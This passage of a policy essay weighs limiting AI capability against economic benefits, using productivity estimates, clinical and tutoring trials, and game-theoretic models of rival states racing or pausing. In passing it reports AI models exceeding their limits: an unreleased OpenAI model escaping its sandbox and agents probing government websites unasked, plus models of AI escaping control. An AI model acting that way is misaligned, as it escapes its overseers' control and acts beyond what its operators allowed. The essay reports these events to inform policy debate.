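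A pause also avoids the risk of training a stronger model, but the models already in use can still cause a catastrophe, and more capable ones are more likely to. A year with AI at the level of top experts is therefore riskier than a year with AI at its 2026 level, unless safety research has offset the added risk. This favours keeping capability low during a long interim period, even if a short pause is worth more late in AI development.

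Gan prefers that a company do the safety research first, putting all its compute into safety at the start and then developing AI at the normal speed. The company's stock of compute doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend more on safety during development. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe under this plan at 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Gan based these figures on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements, so the gap between them is more informative than either number.

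That safety reduces the value customers get from AI. In the version with an 8% risk, they lose 13% of what they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss needs only 7.5 months of study at the start, and customers lose about 4% over five years.

The plan for the interim period is to give people useful AI while researchers work on making more powerful AI safe, but useful services and safety research need the same chips. A government could devote nearly all the chips to medicine and other services, which would make the wait more comfortable and might lower the death rate. But safety research would then go more slowly, so the wait would have to be longer.

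## How far limited AI can raise living standards

People would find a long wait easier to accept if their lives kept improving. The improvement could come from wider use of existing models, from narrow scientific systems such as those that design drugs, or from advances that may need more capable AI. Most proposed limits would delay only the advances that need more capable AI, so how much the limits slow improvement depends on how much of it would come from those advances.

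### What existing models could add

In November 2025, Anthropic estimated how much faster American productivity would grow if AI stopped improving but more people kept adopting it. It sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and asked Claude to estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. Claude estimated that the average task would take about 1.4 hours without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

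The researchers then weighted each task by its share of American wages. They assumed that AI would bring no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations, and that within ten years everyone would use it for the tasks that did. On these assumptions, output per hour would grow by an extra 1.8% a year. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) puts growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, so growth would be more than double the 2010s rate.

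Anthropic sells Claude, but it gave several reasons why the figure for time savings might be too high. Conversations with Claude don't show how long people spend checking and correcting its work afterward. People also tend to give Claude tasks they expect it to do well. Controlled experiments have usually found smaller time savings, from 14% to 56%, and some found that AI slowed people down.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, estimated a far smaller gain in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), with AI raising total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

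Both calculations rely on Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of work affected multiplied by the average saving on that work. Acemoglu estimated that AI could help with 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that firms would find it profitable for 23% of those. He assumed that labour costs on these tasks would fall by 27%. Since labour is only part of the cost of most things, total costs would fall by 14.4%. The result is

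0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%.

In the same units, Anthropic's estimate is about 11% over ten years, roughly 16 times Acemoglu's. Most of the gap comes from Anthropic's larger saving per task. Someone who spends 80% less time on a task works five times as fast, and on the logarithmic scale Anthropic used, that is about six times Acemoglu's 27% saving. Most of the rest comes from the share of work AI affects. Anthropic's total implies that AI would help with about 11% of paid work if the 80% saving were typical, while Acemoglu's figures imply 4.6%.

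Each of these figures has a weakness. Acemoglu took his 27% from experiments with early chatbots. His 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models because a firm can often start using a chatbot without building anything. Anthropic's 80% relies on Claude's own estimates of the time it saves, and the company checked Claude's time estimates against real records only for software tasks.

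Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because experiments had mostly tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and check. He assumed AI would bring only a quarter of the gain on harder tasks, which lowered the estimate to 0.53%. His estimate barely changed over the next two years, despite rapid progress in AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reported it as about 0.55% in June 2026.

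Anthropic lowered its estimate in January 2026, when it repeated the analysis with a million conversations. It adjusted for tasks at which Claude fails, and then for bottlenecks within each job. A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends just as long in the classroom, so the job as a whole speeds up much less than the planning does.

| Estimate | Extra growth in output per hour or per worker | Total after ten years |
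|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first version | 1.8 points a year | 20% |
| Allowing for Claude's failures | 1.0–1.2 points | 10–13% |
| Allowing for failures and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 points | 6–8% |
| Acemoglu | 0.1–0.2 points | 0.9–1.6% |

The larger sample did not independently confirm the original 1.8 points, because the researchers chose a cut-off for how often a task must appear to be counted that reproduced their earlier result. Including rarer tasks would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. The estimates are therefore much less certain than you would expect from figures given to a decimal place, and they could be too high or too low.

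For AI of the 2025 generation, a gain of 6–8% seems more plausible than 20%, because real jobs contain failures and bottlenecks. The gain would come only once, spread over a decade. Growth from this source would end when everyone was using the same AI for the same tasks, so waiting twenty years would not double it. This is far less than the 20 or 30 years of "incredible" growth that Aguirre hoped for from models of GPT-4's size.

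He could still be partly right, because all these methods measure how much faster people do their existing work. Companies might also reorganise around a fixed generation of AI, as factory owners eventually did around electricity, and nobody has a good method for estimating the gains from that. The date of the limit matters too, because the conversations Anthropic sampled in 2025 hardly reflect what the agents of late 2026 can do.

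### What the American economy shows so far

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, looked for these gains in the national figures. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he wrote in November that the signs of higher productivity he could see were "debatable and not large". AI has so far affected the economy mainly through spending. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he calculated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6%.

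A limit on AI would put this spending at risk. Furman notes that the model works about equally well in reverse, so if the building stopped and share prices fell back, GDP would lose roughly what it had gained, but faster. Because investors are paying largely for future AI, a ban on training better models might well set off such a fall. The loss would be small compared with a recession, but people would feel it years before most of the benefits of wider AI use arrived.

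Other economists also see little effect on productivity. Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve staff (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the recent rise in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their capacity. But about 750 executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reported larger gains than the researchers could find in measures such as revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

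Weak figures could mean that AI is not very useful, or that few firms have learned to use it. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all, which favours the second explanation. Furman also favours it. The journalist 冯 quoted him in July as saying that some firms are losing productivity while they experiment, most have not seriously started, and perhaps 10% have worked out how to gain a lot (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026). He added that people use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity would keep rising even if the models never improved.

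That is the best case for limited AI from an economist with no stake in the technology, but it is an argument about potential. Furman's own expectations are moderate. He thinks productivity growth could rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year. He didn't assume that AI would stop improving, so limited AI would presumably raise growth somewhat less.

### Trials in clinics and classrooms

Better medicine and teaching matter more to most people than output per hour, and researchers can test both directly. The largest trial took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a health worker who diagnoses and treats common illnesses but is not a doctor. As the officer types notes, a tool called AI Consult checks them and flags possible mistakes.

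The early results were encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared clinicians with and without the tool. Muriuki (2025) reported in *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* that, across about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

A later trial tested whether the tool improved patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, then followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others, according to ReachMD, so the tool made no measurable difference to treatment failure. Hospital admissions and deaths were also similar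 in both groups, epocrates reports, although the clinicians with AI wrote better notes and chose sounder treatment plans.

The tool may still have helped some people. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that it had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. But most patients at a primary care clinic recover whatever care they receive, so there were only about 200 treatment failures in the trial, too few to detect a modest benefit or harm. Two weeks is also too short to show whether blood pressure is better controlled. The safest reading is that reducing documented errors does not quickly make patients healthier.

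AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. A much narrower kind of AI produced rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used its software to choose a protein and then design a molecule to block it. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

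This result is promising because patients with the disease normally get steadily worse. But the groups were tiny, and the trial mainly tested whether the drug was safe. It will take much larger and longer trials to show whether it helps people live longer.

Tutoring has produced some of the biggest effects. A team led by Gregory Kestin at Harvard had 194 physics students learn one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class where they worked through problems together. The students learned 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations more from the tutor. A gain of 1 standard deviation would lift an average student above about 84% of the class. The tutor used GPT-4, with detailed guidance and worked solutions that the teachers had written. Each student had only one lesson of each kind and took the test straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would last a school year.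 It also can't show whether less motivated children would gain as much.

A limit set at the late-2026 level would permit all of this AI. Under the draft treaty, drug companies could also train new narrow systems, while clinics and schools would have to rely on existing general-purpose models. Judging by the results so far, the Kenyan clinics may need more staff, medicines and follow-up visits before a better model makes much difference to their patients.

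### Faster research and its bottlenecks

The largest hopes for AI concern scientific advances, which Acemoglu left out because he did not expect big ones within ten years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a model of the American economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme progress in AI. Even in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of all cognitive work, faster research raises productivity by less than 1%.

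Their explanation is that research includes physical work, which AI alone can't speed up. A program can propose a thousand molecules overnight, but somebody has to make them, test them on cells and animals, and give the best ones to patients. New ideas also take time to spread through the economy. Korinek and colleagues think their figure is probably a lower limit, because the model leaves out some of the ways AI research could speed up further AI research. The model also stops in 2030, before most new discoveries would reach the market.

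These bottlenecks reduce what people would lose under a limit. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and eight years to test and approve. Limited AI that cut the design stage to one year would deliver the drug in nine years instead of twelve. AI that designed the drug instantly would save only one more year. It could do much better only by choosing drugs that were less likely to fail in trials, by simulating patients well enough to replace some trials, or by persuading regulators to accept less evidence. The first two may well require AI that is far better at modeling disease than existing systems are, so a limit could do medicine the most harm by ruling them out.

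Wider use also depends on buildings, power and equipment. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips. Furman expects the extra spending to keep interest rates higher, which makes it harder to finance new homes. A ban on large training runs might have the modest benefit of easing these pressures, because companies could use the same chips to serve hospitals and schools.

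### What more capable AI might add

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, comes closest to directly estimating the economic cost of limiting AI. Sytsma compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace any worker and firms can run as many copies as their computers can handle. He simulated the years from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, varying how productive AI would be and how much firms would invest in it.

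| | Average growth a year | Economy in 2045, relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.0 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 3.7 |

Sytsma's model covers only tools that help researchers. Twenty years of these tools would leave people only 3% richer than no AI at all, which, taken literally, would weaken the case that limited AI can raise living standards much in the interim. But the model leaves out gains in other work, such as lawyers drafting contracts faster and nurses spending less time on notes, which Anthropic tried to measure. Adding Anthropic's cautious estimate of 6–8% would roughly triple the benefit of Tool World, though it would still be far below that of Agent World.

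The Agent World figures, by contrast, are generous because they assume that developers have made autonomous AI safe, that firms can build enough computers, and that nobody resists the change. A few runs with explosive growth also raise the average, while in the median run the economy grows by 4.6% a year. Even these results fall far short of Plan A's 200-fold rise in a decade.

In Sytsma's model, growth barely improved when AI made up between a tenth and half of all researchers, and the big gains came only once AI made up 90% or more. If that is right, governments can't get most of the benefit by letting AI do a little more research each year while people stay in charge of it. But the result depends on Sytsma's assumption about how discoveries get harder as knowledge grows, which he couldn't check against an economy with AI researchers because none has existed.

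He also calculated that the safety gained from a limit would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much people dislike risk. That is an enormous sum, but a government that took even a small chance of human extinction seriously could reasonably accept that loss. However, people would be certain to lose the growth and could never be sure that they had avoided a catastrophe.

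### Who would receive the gains

Average output is a poor guide to what most people would get. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the American economy is 32% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, but the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 45%. Brown (2026) points out in *How AI might reshape the economy* that workers as a group therefore earn no more than they would have without AI, since 45% of 1.32 is about 0.6. Owners of capital receive the whole gain unless governments tax and redistribute it.

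Office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and almost one in five of them is unemployed. Electricians, builders and others whose work AI can't do earn 34% more, partly because the scenario leaves out rapid progress in robots. In the modest scenario, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

For people who live on their wages, then, a limit would cost much less than the GDP figures suggest, and it would protect many office workers, though builders and electricians could miss out on a large pay rise. Governments could instead pursue the faster growth and share the gains. Anthropic (2026) argues in its policy framework that sharing them is the main challenge, since AI could produce growth without help. A limit would make sharing less urgent, but still necessary. Anthropic also cites evidence that employment has grown more slowly for young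 people starting out in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the models responsible would stay in use under a limit.

Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between income from capital and income from work even if its total effect is small. He also warns that some activities AI adds to GDP, such as manipulative advertising and a costly contest between hackers and defenders, may make people worse off. In one deliberately speculative example, AI raises GDP by 2% but harms people as much as losing 0.72% of their consumption would. Governments that adopted a limit on AI in order to improve people's lives would have to regulate these uses of weak AI as well as prevent the development of strong AI.

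Poor countries have the most to gain from spreading what already exists, because many of their people have no doctor or tutor. But Anthropic's January report found that people in richer countries use Claude more and for a wider range of tasks, while people in poorer countries use it mostly for coursework and a few specific purposes. The gap between countries was closing slowly. Most of the economic estimates cover only the United States, and Acemoglu says the effects on developing countries are harder to judge.

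Limiting AI's capability would not by itself slow its spread to these countries, and a long wait would give them time to catch up. Tight control over who may use AI, as in Dai's version, could slow the spread considerably, and so could a lack of complementary services. The Kenyan child benefited from the AI's warning because a specialist was available to see him, but many rural clinics have nowhere to refer such a patient.

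### What a limit would preserve, delay or forgo

Capping AI capabilities at their late-2026 level would still allow wider use of existing models, which might raise incomes by several percent over a decade, with a fair chance of more if companies reorganise around AI. Wider use could also make individual tutoring available to far more children. The cap would preserve most of what narrow systems contribute to drug design, as long as regulators wrote sensible exceptions for medicine.

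Limiting AI would delay cures that depend on a broad understanding of disease. The delay would be slight for drugs already in trials, because the trials would take years anyway. But cures for ageing, or for diseases whose causes nobody understands, might have to wait until the limit ended.

While the limit held, people would forgo growth at several times the normal rate and, with it, the dividends that Plan A promises. They would lose this growth for good if the limit became permanent. It is also the least certain benefit, because it depends on autonomous AI that is both safe and able to do nearly every job.

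The evidence is weakest that limited AI would reduce deaths, the benefit that matters most to how long the wait should be. In the simplified example, limited AI prevented a third of all deaths, which made the best wait four years longer. No trial has shown an effect close to that size, and in Kenya deaths did not fall measurably. Advocates of a long wait can fairly promise better schooling, quicker paperwork and some new medicines, but not yet a large reduction in deaths during the wait.

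## Whether rival governments and companies would hold back

A government that limits AI gives up some growth, and perhaps a lead over its rivals, to make a catastrophe less likely. If a rival keeps racing, the government makes that sacrifice and still faces much of the danger, because a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten every country. Critics of a worldwide limit conclude that each government will race whatever the others do, but this conclusion holds only under some assumptions.

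### When holding back pays

Carlsmith gives an example with two rival countries. One government puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, because it has more faith in its own safety work. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk is only 10%.

Suppose the government values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.4, a shared order at 0.7 and extinction at 0. These values are illustrative, because Carlsmith supplies only the risks. Multiplying each value by the chance that humanity survives gives the expected value of each choice. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

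| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Government rushes | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | ½ × 0.50 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.33 |

If the rival holds back, the government gets 0.63 by holding back too and only 0.50 by rushing. If the rival rushes, the government gets 0.33 by rushing too and 0.16 by holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither country would gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Both would rather have the stag, but a hunter who doubts his partner will go after a hare he can catch alone.

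With these numbers, the government should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. Verification can raise that confidence, so it would help even if nobody could punish a violation.

The outcome changes if the governments value sharing power less. If the shared order is worth only 0.5, mutual restraint gives 0.45, while rushing against a restrained rival gives 0.50. Each government then rushes no matter what the other does, and both end up with 0.33. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race but each gains by breaking it. Trust can't solve the problem, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still rush. The two countries would need an agreement that penalized cheating.

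The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the value of the shared order falls below about 0.56, so a modest change in officials' attitudes could decide whether the governments hold back. The outcome also depends on progress on safety. If years of restraint cut the risk only to 30%, mutual restraint would be worth 0.49 even with a shared order worth 0.7, and both governments would rush.

A government that saw no danger would get 1 by rushing alone, and 0.7 from either mutual restraint or a mutual rush. It would rush and have nothing to gain from an agreement. Carlsmith warns that a leader who thinks this way makes the situation worse than either game. He also describes a more hopeful case, where a second racer adds so much danger that holding back is the better choice even against a rival that rushes. In this example, joining the race would have to cut humanity's chance of survival by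 more than half, which seems unlikely.

Carlsmith objects to officials assuming that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, because the assumption can be self-fulfilling. If each government assumes the other will race, both will. He doesn't claim that governments are really in a stag hunt.

### How bad a loss of control would have to seem

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Aguirre, 2026) works out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk that its system escapes control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses runs no such risk and may still build superintelligence eventually, but a rival that races is more likely to build it first.

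A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely. *W* is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*.

Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race. In the base case, a state can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 82% by racing while its rival pauses. But if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses a prize worth 1 and suffers a loss of *C* as well. Pausing is better if

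0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*) > 0.82 − 0.50,

which is true when *C* is above about 1.6. Measured from a safe defeat, then, losing control has to be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The table shows what their formulas imply for equally capable states under other assumptions.

| Assumptions | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing pays even against a racer if *C* is above |
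|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but states are less sure what it takes to win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage is 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If *C* lies between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. Both race if *C* is below the lower threshold. A pause is more attractive when a state can't tell whether a sprint would succeed, because it then gains less by sprinting.

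On this scale, the values in Carlsmith's example put *C* at only about 0.7. A government with those values would match a rival's restraint if racing carried a 50% risk of extinction, but under the assumptions in the first row it would race if the risk was 15%. Many people would put *C* far higher, since they would see extinction as much worse than living under a rival's leadership. For a government to hold back, its leaders would also have to believe the risk was real.

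A large lead creates another difficulty. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses for safety and the other state races, because cutting corners is its only good chance of winning. In Plan A, China accepts a deal because it is losing the race, but the model suggests that the losing side could be harder to persuade and that the leader might have to offer it a share of the benefits.

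Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications in their model. Each state chooses only once, and the race ends as soon as one wins, although in reality the loser might still build its own system. They expect adding more countries would leave less room for a moratorium. They also treat each state as a single rational actor, while an American president has to think about the next election. The model shows that self-interest doesn't rule out a moratorium, but not that one is likely.

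### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Governments that don't trust each other might restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers. If one state raced to build superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking its data centres or, in an extreme case, bombing them.

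The threat of sabotage could change a government's choice without any treaty. When the shared order was worth 0.5, rushing alone gave 0.50 and mutual restraint gave 0.45. Suppose sabotage leaves a rushing government with 0.35, because it loses its data centres and its rival's goodwill. Rushing is then worse on average than mutual restraint if the chance of sabotage is above one in three.

Carlsmith sees an advantage in a system that grows out of existing rivalries without anyone having to organise it. But he thinks it looks dangerously unstable, because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects. A country with well-protected data centres could rush as it pleased. Its rivals would see the defences being built and might attack before they were finished.

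Another weakness of threatening to attack dangerous AI projects is that they are hard to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre but not a better algorithm, so a government might miss a rival's dangerous project or attack a harmless one. The government under attack would then have to guess whether the attacker only wanted to stop a training run or was starting a war. The threat of attack also gives governments no way to decide together when more capable AI has become safe enough to build.

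Sabotage probably works better as a fallback within an agreement, as in the draft treaty and Plan A. Governments are less likely to misread each other if they have agreed on what is forbidden and have inspectors in each other's data centres.

### Whether restraint would concentrate power

Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is that it might put too much power in too few hands. He isn't very worried about regulation within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration decides which aircraft may fly, but it doesn't build aircraft, and several companies still compete to sell them. A national AI regulator could work the same way, reading each company's confidential evidence of safety and deciding whether that company may proceed.

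This separation is much harder to maintain between rival countries. To judge whether an American system was safe, an international regulator would need to know how the company had trained it. If some of the regulator's staff were Chinese, or might be secretly working for China, American officials would assume that the company's training secrets would reach Beijing, and worry that a covert project could use them.

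Governments could avoid the problem by sharing their methods openly, as Plan A requires, but the leading country would then give up any advantage its algorithms gave it. They could forbid all further progress, but that would leave no way to approve a safe system. Or they could merge their efforts into a single project, but its leaders might end up controlling the world's only superintelligence.

The danger is greatest if one country or alliance becomes strong enough to impose restraint on everyone else. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar strategy in which a coalition of democracies would gain military superiority through AI, block its adversaries' access to chips, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Such a coalition could enforce a limit without China's consent, but it would first have to race its rivals to gain that superiority,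 and other countries would have to trust it to use its power well.

Defenders of restraint can reply that unrestrained AI also concentrates power, since the winner of a race might dominate the world without having agreed to any limits. Carlsmith adds that even a government unconvinced by warnings about alignment might join an agreement in order to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency, and setting expiry dates for the bodies' powers. These are sensible precautions against abuse, though expiry dates would make a long interim period harder to sustain.

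A related objection is that restraint would favour authoritarian states. Democracies might regulate their companies while authoritarian governments did not, or they might lose their lead while everyone waited. An agreement could in principle keep every country at its current position, but Carlsmith expects that in practice the leaders could lose some or all of their advantage. He thinks advocates of AI safety have been too slow to admit this risk. Some believe that even permanent dictatorship would be far better than extinction, or that nobody could control a superintelligence anyway. He doesn't think either belief justifies ignoring the problem.

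Suppose the government in the first example regards a world led by its rival as no better than extinction, and so values it at 0 instead of 0.4. It would still do better to hold back if its rival does, but it now needs to be 66% confident that the rival will, up from 57%, because being cheated would be worse. Fear of an authoritarian rival is therefore a good reason to demand strict verification. It becomes a reason to race against a restrained rival only if the government also expects the agreement to let that rival catch up, which would make the shared order less attractive.

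### What governments and companies have done so far

Between October 2025 and early December 2026, public figures, companies and governments took many steps related to restraint, but few of those steps limited how capable AI could become.

| Step | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Neither capability nor release |
| Opinion polls, 2023 to 2025 | Neither |
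| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Capability, at one company for about two weeks |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Capability, at one company until 1 October |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Neither |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Neither |
| American chip restrictions, November 2026 | Capability, in China only |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Neither, but it covers one kind of use |

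The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, replied that a moratorium by one country would give China a huge advantage. It cited plans by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence.

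The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this, but the 2023 poll they cite found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, which is a broader claim. In a YouGov poll the same year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. A politician who proposed a limit would probably start with public sympathy. However, people give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and support might fall once they saw what a limit would require them to give up.

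OpenAI went further than any government by pausing some of its own training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where researchers test it. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that month that the pause would last two weeks and cover some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

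In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had searched federal government websites in ways nobody had asked them to. Hours later, it announced another pause in training. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes a statement in which the company said it would resume only once it was confident it had more safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

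These pauses show that a leading company can stop when it is alarmed, even in a competitive market. But they lasted only days or weeks, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to continue. As Bostrom noted, a company that doesn't want to fall behind can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. That rule could limit capability if an outside body enforced it, but as a company guideline it depends on the company's willingness to follow it.

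OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told staff that rival companies might coordinate a voluntary pause, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui expected agreement to be difficult. OpenAI might have given up less than usual by pausing training, because it was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Carlsmith has more hope for domestic regulation, because a government can bind every company in the country, so the companies don't have to trust each other.

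The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Reuters's December article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors might produce the kind of evidence a future limit would need, but the companies can train and release whatever they like in the meantime.

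The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind, so the accord covers much more than superintelligence in the usual sense. So does the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China, which Berkowitz (2026) described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes it simply as a dialogue on AI, in which the two countries will discuss risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

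Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that he expected America and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said, when he agreed to the incident channel, that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel could still be useful if an AI escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, because a quick warning might prevent the victim from treating the attack as an act of war.

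Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the American government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions may slow China down, but they are a way of competing. They also give China more reason to make its own chips, which American officials would find harder to control. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

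These contacts fall well short of justifying the 57% confidence in the first example, because neither government has offered to stop or agreed to inspections. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published in March, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London policy institute, argue that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. They say the United States has no incentive to accept limits by treaty because it is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, while China can't accept checks that would show outsiders its models and how it trains them.

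They think a crisis could change this. The Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. In the moratorium model's terms, a disaster would make leaders put a higher value on *C*. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare draft treaties and emergency procedures in advance, because a rushed response may be a bad one. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a mild test of this idea. A few months later, governments had a dialogue and an incident channel, but no limit on training. A disaster large enough to produce a limit might do terrible harm, and if it involved an AI that nobody could stop, the limit would come too late.

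Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful because they believe governments increasingly see a loss of control as harmful. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, when governments held the first summits on AI safety and set up institutes to study it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a retreat since then, with the European Union paying more attention to competitiveness and the Trump administration trying to protect companies from regulation. The meetings of late 2026 suggest that leaders now take accidents more seriously but don't yet fear them enough to give up a lead.

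### Why limiting release would not end the race

Companies might find it easier to stop releasing stronger models than to stop building them. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

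A model that stays inside the company can still help build its successor, so rivals have as much reason to race as before. They may have more, because they can't see how far ahead the company is.

Published results also give rivals reason to worry. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Even without access to such a model, a foreign government can conclude that it could help with codebreaking or weapons research.

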